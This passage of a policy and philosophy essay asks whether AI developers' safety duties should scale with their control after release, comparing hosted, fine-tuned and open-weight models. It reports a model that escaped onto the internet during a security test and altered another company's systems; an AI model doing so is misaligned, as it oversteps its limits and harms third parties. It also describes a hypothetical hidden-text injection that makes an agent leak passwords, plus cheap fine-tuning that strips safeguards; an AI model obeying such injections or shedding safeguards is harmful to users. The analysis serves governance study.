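# Scaling AI developers' safety duties to the control they keep after release

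## The question and the three ways of releasing a model

How an AI developer releases a model determines how much control it has over the model afterward. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch what people do with it, change it and switch it off, but a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can do little of this for the copies other people hold. Both may owe safety duties to the public, meaning things they must do to keep the model from harming people. Should those duties shrink along with the developer's control, stay the same, or grow? Lawmakers, courts and developers now have to answer that question for very capable models.

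### What a developer releases

Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training program adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well and does the other tasks its developer wants. To produce an answer, a computer converts the user's text into numbers, runs them through a fixed series of calculations with the weights to get the next fragment of text, and repeats. Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run it without asking its developer. They can also train it further to change how it behaves, which is known as fine-tuning.

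A hosted model stays on its developer's servers. Users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic, is a current example. Users send text and get text back, but they cannot access the weights.

A fine-tuning service lets the customer change the model without getting the weights. The customer uploads examples of the behavior it wants, and the developer trains the model on them and runs the changed version, all on its own servers. Google has offered this for some of its Gemini models through its cloud business. The customer can change a good deal this way, including things the developer would rather keep. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that fine-tuning can strip safety features from closed models too.

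Open weights are weights that the developer publishes for anyone to download, run and change. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, 2026, is currently the strongest open-weight model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models fit on a personal device and others need specialized hardware. People have to own or rent that hardware to run the second kind.

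These are points on a range, and many releases fall between or beyond them. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for developers who publish the training data and code along with the weights, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their data, partway there. A model can also move along the range. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, it promised to release the weights at the end of the month, so for about two weeks the model was available only as a hosted service.

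Continuing control is a developer's ability to influence how its model behaves and how people use it after release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses in them, decide who gets access, or withdraw the model.

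A developer can have this control over some copies of a model but not others. Moonshot publishes Kimi and also runs it for its own customers. It has the same powers over the copies on its own servers as Anthropic has over Claude, but it lacks them over everybody else's copies. Control over a hosted model also has gaps. Competitors can train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation, and the original developer cannot switch off the result. But a customer's fine-tuned version of a hosted model stays where the developer can find it, and MacCarthy does not address that difference when comparing open and closed models.

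### The dispute of 2026

Open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by months rather than years for some time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the first publicly available proprietary model to reach a given score on a common index to the release of a major open-weight model that equals it. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, was 130, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag has not steadily shrunk on this measure, but a model two or three months behind can now do more.

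Cyberattack skills are the clearest case, and AISI did find that the gap between open-weight and hosted models was narrowing there. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading hosted models from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned against assuming that open-weight models would soon repeat the large jumps that two hosted models made in April 2026, and the warning looks sensible. The Decoder reported that in tests by AISI and its US counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to write attack code.

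Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that US officials had considered several measures against Chinese open-weight models and dropped them all before Kimi K3's success revived the idea of a ban. On July 24, a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. It argues that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and let more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, though both mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign.

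Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely in biology, where a working defense against a new virus can take years. Critics of the closed labs suspect a commercial motive behind such warnings. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, says the leading closed labs want the government to eliminate their open competitors.

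The two camps still agree that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. This is the fact that matters most for safety duties, though the camps disagree about what follows from it. The industry letter concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, and Amodei says that nobody can withdraw the weights.

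The US government has so far avoided a ban. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, it turned to making American models more competitive, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. Its voluntary safety framework for advanced models states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). MacCarthy reads this as leaving open-weight models out of the review altogether. The wording Axios describes is narrower, since it concerns models already released, but this is hard to confirm because the White House does not plan to publish the framework. In November the administration was weighing a milder step than a ban, which would require US companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, would have to do so on its website,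 according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

Most of these proposals distinguish models by country of origin and put the burden on the American firms that use or run them. They contain very little about the duties of open-weight model developers, whether American or Chinese.

### Duty, liability and blame

People in this debate use "responsibility" to mean at least three things. A duty is something one must do. Liability determines who pays after harm has happened. Blame is a judgment that someone acted badly, given what they knew and could have done.

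Breaching a duty, owing compensation and deserving blame often occur separately. A driver who runs a red light on an empty street has breached a duty but caused no damage to pay for. An employer may have to pay for damage an employee caused, even if the employer did everything right. A company that knows of a danger no rule covers and keeps quiet about it can deserve blame without having broken any law.

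US officials considered and dropped a measure that combined a duty with liability. It would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and would accept liability for a breach. The guarantee is a duty and accepting liability is a promise to pay, and both would have fallen on a company that did not build the model. A Senate draft from September combines a duty with a veto. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators want AI firms to owe a duty of care, which in law generally means taking reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and want the government to have the power to block unsafe models. That veto could stop a release even where nobody has breached a duty or owes any money.

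The distinction matters because a developer's inability to act after release answers some charges better than others. If a developer cannot repair copies of its model on other people's computers, it has a strong answer to the claim that it had a duty to repair them. But that doesn't settle who should pay the people those copies harmed, because the law sometimes makes a party pay for harm it could not have stopped at the time. It also doesn't clear the developer of blame for publishing the weights if it had good reason to expect trouble.

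### The main answers

One answer is that each party's duties should match what it controls, as Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). In his view, releasing a model's weights splits up the control that a hosted provider has alone. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A site that distributes the weights controls what it checks and displays. A company that builds a product on the model controls which data and tools the product can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users control whether they deliberately misuse it.

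Buytaert compares this with road safety, where the government sets standards for carmakers, tests for drivers and license conditions for bars. The comparison with Drupal is more useful here because the project still has security work to do after it loses control of the copies. It cannot update other people's websites, but when someone reports a security hole, it prepares a fix, publishes a warning and tells site owners to upgrade.

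Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, draws on recent state laws to reach a similar position, that obligations should reflect what an actor actually knows and controls. Slater's main example is a California law that required operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup. The requirement suits Apple and Microsoft but is a very bad fit for a volunteer project with no user accounts, and legislators amended the law. The amendment is a slightly awkward example of the principle because it exempts anyone who distributes software under a license that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. The exemption depends on the license, so a distributor could qualify while keeping a good deal of control.

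A second answer is that a capable model should have to pass the same tests however it is released. MacCarthy argues for this with the example of two Meta models. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the successor from the same tests because of a business decision. He adds that the ability of users to remove an open-weight model's safeguards is no reason to leave them out. Amodei also wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the tests to find out whether open ones carry more risk.

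The third answer is that giving up control should itself raise the duty at release. A developer that publishes weights cannot count on being able to correct a flaw later, as a developer that hosts its model can, so it should have to be surer of the model beforehand. AISI says that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse, which supports this answer, although AISI does not draw this conclusion about duties. Buytaert comes close to it, allowing that release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control over a model that made catastrophe much easier, and proposing a strict test for blocking such releases. The main worry about a higher duty is that only the largest companies could afford to meet it, which would protect them from competition without necessarily making anyone safer.

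These answers conflict less than they seem to. Buytaert and MacCarthy both make testing the developer's job, and one could give every model the same tests but require better results from a model that its developer can't take back. The first and third answers are harder to reconcile. If duties track the control a developer has at each moment, publishing the weights removes most of them, but if giving up control raises the duty, publishing becomes the more demanding choice.

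### A flaw on day 60

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model called Larch and releases it on day 0. The developer could offer Larch as a hosted model, through a fine-tuning service, or with open weights. The weights and the tests before release are the same in all three versions of the case.

On day 60 an outside researcher reports a dangerous flaw. Many customers use Larch as an agent that reads documents and web pages and then takes actions on their computers. A certain pattern of words, hidden in a page, makes Larch send the customer's passwords to whoever wrote the page. The flaw has been there since training, and the developer's tests missed it. Nobody is known to have exploited it yet. The developer can train a corrected version within a week.

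| | Hosted model | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the weights on day 60 | The developer | The developer | The developer and everyone who downloaded them |
| Where Larch runs | The developer's servers | The developer's servers | The developer's servers, other companies' servers and private computers |
| Changed versions | None | 400, one for each customer | About 900 public ones, and an unknown number of private ones |

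In the first story, the developer can replace Larch for every user at once, or switch it off while working on the correction. In the second, the developer can switch off all 400 customer versions, but correcting the original does not correct them, so each needs further training. In the third, the developer can correct its own copies and publish the new weights with a warning. People who hold other copies may not hear about the new weights, and those who do will decide whether to install them.

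## Listing what a developer can still do after release

To decide whether Larch's developer owes a repair on day 60, we first need to know which repairs it could make. The words "open" and "closed" are too coarse to identify them. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, splits AI systems into components, such as data, weights and operating records, each of which can be more or less open. The paper mentions SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have imposed duties after release that publishers of weights could not perform, because they cannot patch copies that other people hold.

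Continuing control consists of five powers. A developer may be able to see how people use its model, refuse a particular user, change the model, withdraw it, and reach the people who run it through a notice or a licence.

| Lever | Hosted model | Fine-tuning service | Open weights, for copies that others hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing use | Sees requests and answers | Also sees the customer's training examples | Sees only what people publish or report |
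| Refusing a user | Can close accounts | Can also reject a training job | Cannot refuse anyone who has the file |
| Changing the model | One change reaches every user | Must change each customer's version separately | Can publish new weights, which holders may ignore |
| Withdrawing the model | Can switch it off | Can switch off every version | Can take down its own download page |
| Notice or licence | Can write to every account holder and close accounts that break the terms | The same | Can publish a warning and, in principle, sue |

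A developer that also runs its own open-weight model as a service, as Moonshot does with Kimi, belongs in the first column for that service.

### Seeing use and refusing users

The developer of a hosted model can scan traffic with software, have staff check what the software flags, slow down or close an account, and investigate afterward. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list these among the powers that a host keeps and a publisher of weights gives up for every downloaded copy.

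Developers can miss a great deal even with these powers, as a case in Canada shows. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for breaking the company's usage policy. Staff reviewed and closed the account. They considered telling the police but decided against it because, as OpenAI later explained in a letter to a Canadian minister, they saw no credible and imminent planning. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, the account's owner went on to kill eight people and injure about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The shooter had also got past the systems meant to keep banned users out and had a second account. OpenAI found it only after police released the shooter's name, according to WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*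 (2026).

The monitoring detected something eight months before the attack, but banning the account did not stop the person. It is unclear whether calling the police would have prevented the attack. If the person had used an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer would have had nothing to flag in June and no records to give the police in February.

A fine-tuning service gives the developer more to inspect, because customers have to submit their training examples. The developer can screen the examples, refuse the job, test the finished version before the customer can use it, and shut it down later. Toh and Jain argue that a provider can detect and stop an attempt to strip a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, while a publisher of weights can do neither. They are right that only the provider can stop it, but detecting it is harder than they suggest, because the training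 examples can look harmless.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets accidentally weakened models' safeguards. (The framework is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.) An insurer could fine-tune Larch on thousands of polite letters and get a version that refuses fewer dangerous requests. The developer has to put the same dangerous requests to the model before and after training and compare how often it refuses, because reading the letters would not reveal the problem.

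*SafeTune* (2026) is a software library for measuring and repairing the damage that fine-tuning does to safeguards, and the fine-tuned models released with it refuse less often than the originals. It is designed for whoever did the fine-tuning, since they are in the best position to do this work. With open weights, that is the modifier, someone other than the developer who changes a released model. In a fine-tuning service, the customer picks the examples but the developer runs the training and keeps the logs, so the developer is at least as well placed as the customer. The logs could matter a good deal, because *SafeTune* leaves open whether its advice on repairs holds for a model that someone else trained and left no records for.

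Once people have downloaded a model, its developer has to rely on indirect signs of how they use it. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models, checking modified versions that people post publicly, and sharing warnings between companies. A developer can also hide a fingerprint in the weights to help trace a modified model back to its source, though a determined person can remove it. With these methods, a developer can learn that a type of misuse exists but will rarely learn who is doing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, though any such count leaves out versions that people keep private.

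Refusing users is no longer possible either, and the model's own refusals are a weak substitute. Anyone who runs the weights can switch off the filters around a model, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of one open-weight model for less than $200 of computing. The largest models are more of an obstacle, as Tse and colleagues note, because running and fine-tuning them takes expertise and a lot of hardware. I wouldn't

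 put much weight on that obstacle, because one well-equipped group can strip a model and publish the result for everybody else.

Openness does let many more people examine the model, so outsiders may find a flaw like Larch's sooner. The developer then learns about the flaw, but still doesn't learn who is exploiting it.

### Changing and withdrawing the model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, whose release the company could not reverse.

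The GPT-4o update was a fairly easy case, even among hosted models, because OpenAI had an acceptable earlier version to restore. Larch has had its flaw since training, so on day 60 its developer has no sound version to restore. The developer must either cut off every customer for a week or keep running a model that can leak their passwords. Being able to reverse the GPT-4o update also didn't help until somebody noticed the problem.

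With a fine-tuning service, the developer has to retrain the 400 customer versions of Larch and then test each one again, since the retraining may itself weaken the safeguards. *SafeTune* leaves open whether a repair survives repeated rounds of fine-tuning.

Withdrawing open weights mostly means making them harder to find. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that sites such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, can take a model down, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still get the model from someone who kept a copy.

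Nobody seems to have measured directly how many users install a correction when a developer publishes one. The closest evidence comes from *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 323 open-source software projects that use downloadable AI models. The study compared each release of a project with the next, looking for changes in the project's AI models and software libraries, the packages of ready-made code that most programs rely on.

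| | AI models | Software libraries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release pairs with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Share of changes that were additions | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Share that were removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Share that were replacements by a different model or library | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Share that were version updates | Not counted | 38.9% |

Projects mostly add models and keep the old ones. Of the 328 model changes for which developers wrote down a reason, only 11 were responses to an update of a model or of the software it depends on. This suggests that publishing a better version of an open-weight model may not lead many projects to replace the flawed one.

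But the study measures adoption only indirectly. Many of these models may never have had a corrected version to install, and the researchers did not count version updates for models as they did for libraries. They would also miss updates in a project that loads a model by name and automatically receives new files under that name. And the projects are public code on GitHub, whose maintainers may act quite differently from a company that runs Larch for paying customers and has just read that it leaks passwords. The figures support only the weak conclusion that a developer shouldn't assume people will replace a model just because a better one is available.

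### Reaching people by notice or licence

A host has an address for every account holder and can send them a warning, but a developer that publishes weights usually has to post its warning where it posted the model and hope that people come back to read it. Requiring registration before download would give the developer a list of addresses, but only for people who downloaded from that page, and some will go elsewhere to avoid registering. Banyongrakkul and colleagues describe one programmer who switched models to avoid the first one's licence terms and account requirement.

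Developers usually put warnings in the model card, a page that describes the model and its limits. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a card, and 75% of the 500 had fields about safety, but only 21% referred to an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, but neither the cards nor the licence terms mention it.

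A policy that users never see is hard to enforce. Chae and colleagues explain that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms placed behind a link without clear notice to users. About 61% of the models came with permissive open-source licences. These licences grant such broad rights to use and change a model that they leave little legal room for a separate list of forbidden uses. They also rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights.

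Even clear restrictions tend to disappear as people build on a model. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used 2.14 million Hugging Face model pages to trace the descendants of 1,916 models whose licences carried ethical restrictions. They counted each fine-tuning, merger or other modification as one step. Public evidence of the restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps. At that rate, about a fifth is left after three steps.

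Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from the public record which restrictions applied. This was possible for 38% of models after one step, and the share rose and fell for a few steps before dropping to 9% at the seventh. Missing documentation explains much of the decline. The study measured only documentation, not compliance, and someone may follow a restriction without repeating it on a model page, or repeat it and ignore it.

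Some people who modify a model replace its licence terms with looser ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found models whose licence forbids commercial use but whose descendants carried the MIT licence, which permits it. The developer could look for such cases on public pages, but finding out what people do with a model is much harder. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) calls the tools for tracking this "severely lacking".

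*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) gives reasons for letting developers tighten a licence after release, including misuse that nobody foresaw and safeguards that turn out to be faulty. Revoking the licence for Larch could well persuade a company with lawyers to stop using it, but would do nothing about an anonymous user with a copy on a laptop.

### How far a fix gets

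The following figures are invented. Suppose Larch's developer publishes corrected weights a week after the report on day 60. Of all use of Larch, 30% runs on the developer's own service, 45% at third-party hosts (companies that run the model on their servers for their own customers) and 25% on private machines. The developer fixes its own service. Hosts with 80% of the hosted traffic install the correction, as do private users who account for 20% of private use. The fix then reaches

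30 + (0.80 × 45) + (0.20 × 25) = 30 + 36 + 5 = 71% of use.

The developer controls only 30 of those 71 points. The other 41 depend on other people's decisions, including 36 that depend on the hosts. Persuading the remaining hosts would add 9 points. To gain as much from private users, the developer would have to raise their adoption from 20% to 56%. There are probably far fewer hosts than private users, and the developer can identify the hosts, so it makes sense to contact them first. This does not settle whether the hosts then have a duty to act.

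The calculation assumes everyone runs the original Larch. If a quarter of the traffic at the cooperating hosts runs on versions that modifiers have fine-tuned, the corrected weights don't fix that traffic, which accounts for 9 percentage points, and the fix reaches 62%.

Who the fix misses matters even more. Larch's flaw endangers the people who run it, so they have a good reason to install the fix. If the flaw were instead that Larch helps write ransomware when a request is phrased a certain way, criminals would keep the old version. The fix might still reach 71% of use, but the remaining 29% would include most of the people it was supposed to stop. For misuse, the share of use that a fix reaches can be a poor measure of how much danger is left.

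### Where the list goes wrong

An easy mistake is to count control that exists only on paper. In comments to the US government, Meta and the image-model maker Stability AI both cited their use policies as a way to limit harmful uses. Yet *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (December 2024) reported that no model creator was known to have gone to court to enforce such terms, even where there was clear evidence of misuse, though one may have done so since.

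Unenforced terms still have some effect. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) expects private companies to comply with them in most cases, because breaking them carries a legal risk. But when a developer lists its licence as a means of control, a rule-maker should ask when the developer last enforced it and against whom. A host that says it monitors use should be asked the same question. A company that collects logs but never looks at them is able to see misuse, and should be recorded as having that ability, but the logs are not protecting anyone yet.

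Licence terms also do not necessarily bind everyone who uses the model. Suppose a third-party host downloads Larch and accepts its licence, and a software firm then pays the host for access. The firm never downloads the weights and may never see the model card. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* reports an argument that under such licences the host need not enforce the restrictions against users further down the chain, and the developer cannot sue those users itself. A developer can write a stricter licence. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to pass on the agreement too. But a clause about passing on copies may not cover a host that sells only the model's answers, so the developer would also need wording that covers hosted use and some way to check that hosts comply.

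Hosting a model also gives a developer only partial control over it, though people tend to treat that control as complete. The Tumbler Ridge case and ordinary attacks on safeguards both show its limits. Bengio and colleagues found that developers had made their models harder to trick but attackers still succeeded at a high rate. Attackers can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses that a similar hosted model shares, without the host seeing.

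A host can lose control of its model if someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. After a theft, the developer could still correct and switch off its own service, but it would have no more power over the stolen copies than a publisher has over downloaded ones, and it might not know they existed.

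## Deciding whether inability cancels a duty

Larch's developer can replace the model on its own servers but not on a stranger's laptop. If someone accuses it of failing to repair the laptop's copy, its obvious defense is that it couldn't. This defense relies on the principle that a person has a duty to do something only if they can do it, which philosophers call "ought implies can." Stern (2004) notes in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?* that few philosophers reject the principle outright, but that they disagree about how much it can prove. Their disagreement matters here because people want to use the principle to prove the rather ambitious claim that a developer with less control has lighter duties.

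### What the principle claims

Duties and abilities both come and go, so a careful statement of the principle mentions two times:

If at time t1 an agent ought to do A at time t2, then at t1 the agent can do A at t2.

The contrapositive swaps the two halves and negates each of them. It is logically the same claim, and it is the form that anyone pleading inability relies on:

If at time t1 an agent cannot do action A at time t2, then it is not true at t1 that the agent ought to do A at t2.

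Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, gives the example of someone who has an evening appointment and misses the noon flight they needed to get there. In the morning, this person can keep the appointment and has a duty to. By the afternoon they can't, so under the principle that a duty requires the ability to fulfil it, they no longer have the duty. Missing the flight doesn't show that they had no duty in the morning, because the principle compares duty and ability at the same moment.

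The gap between t1 and t2 also matters. Kühler's *Demanding the Impossible* (2015) discusses a driver who has to take a friend to the airport in the afternoon but whose car is at the garage until noon. Being unable to drive in the morning doesn't cancel the driver's duty. Likewise, Larch's developer has no corrected version to install on day 60 but can have one by day 67, so it can already have a duty on day 60 to install it on day 67. Kühler would drop t1, ask only whether the agent can act at t2, and add a separate duty to prepare. On either view, Larch's developer would have to start training on day 60 and install the result a week later.

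### What counts as being able

Vranas considers an agent able to do something if she has the necessary skill, physical capacity and knowledge, and is in a situation that allows her to use them. Ability in this sense doesn't depend on how much she would sacrifice by acting, so she can be able to do something that would kill her, though nobody could reasonably expect her to do it.

| Sense of "can" | Vranas's example | Larch's developer |
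| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill and physical capacity | A chess player can beat an opponent who usually beats her | Can retrain Larch, though the first attempt may fail |
| Knowing how | Someone who never learned chess can't play it, even if able to push the pieces around | Can't repair a flaw until somebody works out how |
| Opportunity | Nobody can beat an opponent who refuses to play | Has the corrected weights but no access to a stranger's laptop |
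| Bearable cost (not part of Vranas's "can") | Someone "cannot" bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet | Would lose customers by switching Larch off for a week |

Companies often say they cannot do something when they mean it is expensive. A developer that says it cannot switch off its hosted model because customers would leave is still able to switch it off. It may have a good objection that the duty is too demanding, but "ought implies can" doesn't support that objection.

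Some obstacles can't count as inabilities, or the principle that inability cancels a duty becomes absurd. The legal philosopher Gardner (2013) points out in *Reasons and Abilities* that if every obstacle counted, including ignorance, bad temper and not feeling like it, people would be able to do only what they actually do. Nobody could then have a reason to do something they didn't do. So managers' reluctance doesn't make a developer unable to act. Neither does not yet knowing which third-party hosts run Larch, if the developer could find out by looking.

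### Why many philosophers accept it

One argument that inability cancels a duty is that if "ought" is supposed to help people decide what to do, it has no use when their decisions can't make a difference. R. M. Hare imagined a sailor whom a gale is driving onto the French coast. The sailor can wonder whether he will land in France, but he can't deliberate about whether to, because nothing he decides will change where he lands.

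In *"The Thing To Do" Implies "Can"*, Southwood argues that an act a person can't perform is never the thing for that person to do. Deciding to do something is the correct answer to the question of what to do only if it was correct to ask whether to do it. Asking that about something you can't do is a mistake, as when someone who speaks no Russian asks whether to discuss Dostoyevsky in Russian with a neighbor. Southwood doesn't assume that whatever we ought to do is also the thing to do. Without that assumption, the argument doesn't establish that "ought" implies "can", though it does seem to establish the principle for advice.

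Vranas offers a three-step proof that you have an obligation only if you can fulfill it. If you have an obligation to do something, you have a reason to do it. If you have a reason to do it, it is a potential action of yours. If it is a potential action of yours, you have the ability and the opportunity to do it. The last step is true by definition, so most of the dispute is about the second.

Gardner denies the middle step. People who use wheelchairs have a reason to campaign for accessible buses, and the simplest explanation is that they already have a reason to travel by bus, even while they can't board one. Vranas objects that views of this kind would also give a parent a reason to run faster than light if that would save a baby from a train. Gardner can avoid this implication because he limits reasons to what some conceivable human being could do. I think Gardner has the stronger argument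 about reasons.

But Gardner leaves the question of duties for another occasion, so one can accept the bus example and still hold that a duty requires the ability to perform it.

Vranas also gives an example about duties in particular. You have promised to return a friend's rare book by 9 am, but you have lost it in a distant country. At 8:30 someone offers you the only other copy at a price you can easily afford, and your friend would be about as happy with that one. Clearly you ought to buy it and hand it over, and you don't owe your friend two books. Vranas concludes that the duty to return the original ended before the deadline, when returning it became impossible. A critic could answer that you owed a copy all along, but the example still shows how naturally a feasible duty replaces an impossible one.

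Kühler defends the principle on different grounds, as an answer to the practical question of whether it is fair or sensible to demand what people can't do. Kühler argues that the principle isn't a truth about the meaning of "ought", because an impossible demand isn't a contradiction like "married bachelor". People understand such a demand and object to it.

### Why others reject it

Michael Stocker, an early critic, described a man who ought to clear broken glass from a path that barefoot children use. Some of the children tie him to a tree. He can fairly protest that they are keeping him from something he ought to do, which seems to imply that he still ought to do it. A defender can reply that he had the duty until he was tied up, which is enough to explain his complaint. Stocker also thought it a bad joke to suggest that a debtor who squanders the money no longer ought to repay it, but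 inability that people bring on themselves raises separate problems.

Excuses are a bigger problem for the principle. Suppose a careful driver skids on ice, injures a pedestrian, apologizes and explains that there was no way to stop. If the driver's inability removed the duty not to hit the pedestrian, the driver did nothing that calls for an excuse or an apology. Gardner makes the related point that people who offer inability as an excuse concede that they had no justification for failing to act.

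Vranas replies that many such apologies only express regret. Someone who missed an appointment while unconscious in the hospital can be sorry without admitting to a wrong. A duty that ended unfulfilled can also give rise to other duties, such as a duty to explain. This reply works better for the appointment than for the pedestrian, to whom the driver seems to owe more than an expression of regret. On either view, a developer may owe an explanation to people whose copies it could not repair, so the dispute makes less difference for developers than one might expect.

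Philosophers including Peter Graham have also discussed compulsions as counterexamples. Kleptomaniacs supposedly can't help stealing, yet they ought not to steal. Vranas answers that they generally manage not to steal in front of a police officer, so resisting must be very hard rather than impossible.

### Weaker versions

Stern accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that it is wrong to blame people for what they can't control. But this supports only "blame implies can". We can judge an act wrong without blaming the person who did it, so an agent's inability doesn't show that the act met the standard. Stern is arguing against the philosopher James Griffin, who holds that moral norms must fit human capacities or they are not norms at all. Griffin argues, among other things, that a standard nobody can meet is pointless. Stern replies that it may still inspire people, and that even a pointless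 standard could be correct.

People usually credit Kant with the principle, and Stern reads him in the same modest way. On Stern's reading, Kant's statement that "duty commands nothing but what we can do" concerns what morality can command us to do and doesn't reduce morality itself to fit our abilities. Gardner adds that Kant argued in the opposite direction from most people today, concluding that we must be able to do something because we ought to do it. That would be a risky way to judge what a software company can do.

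Another way to weaken the principle is to say that "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation, as "there's a gas station around the corner" suggests that the station is open. King (2017), in *'Ought Implies Can'*, objects that speakers can't always cancel this supposed suggestion, as they could a real one. King also objects that such accounts neglect the contrapositive. A developer pleading inability needs the contrapositive, because it argues from being unable to do something to having no duty to do it.

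*Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) proposes that "ought" implies "can" in some uses of "ought" but not in others. Suppose that at 8:57 a student hasn't started writing a paper due at 9:00, and the professor says "you ought to hand it in by nine." The professor may be stating an ideal, which holds whatever the student can do. If the professor is giving advice, the sentence makes no sense, because three minutes isn't enough. If the professor is assigning blame, inability excuses the student unless the student is to blame for it, so a student who spent the month in a coma is excused.

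This distinction explains why both sides of the debate can sound right. The explanation may be too easy, since it implies that the professor and the student don't disagree, and Bradley spends some time on that worry. Still, the distinction is very useful for Larch. "Every copy ought to have the fix" is true as an ideal but useless as an instruction to the developer on day 60. A rule-maker who wants to tell developers what to do needs the "ought" of advice, and the case for the principle is good when "ought" is used in that sense.

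An ideal can also be binding in some sense without binding anyone in particular. In *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can* (Vranas, 2024), a company's network crashes five minutes before its tax return is due. Nobody can file the return on time, so nobody has a duty to, but one might still hold that the law requires it. Vranas also imagines a fire code that requires every building to have an emergency exit, written by legislators who couldn't agree on whether owners or builders should provide it. Like that fire code, a rule that every copy of a dangerous model must get a fix would set a standard and leave open who has to meet it.

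### From a limit to a scale

Even at full strength, "ought implies can" sets only a limit: without the ability, there is no duty. The claim that duties should grow and shrink with control is much bigger. To see how much bigger, let c be a developer's control, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and let D be the weight of its duties. The principle requires only that D = 0 when c = 0. All of these invented rules satisfy it:

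| Rule for c above 0 | D when c = 0.3 | D when c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty matches control: D = c | 0.3 | 1 |
| Any control brings the full duty: D = 1 | 1 | 1 |
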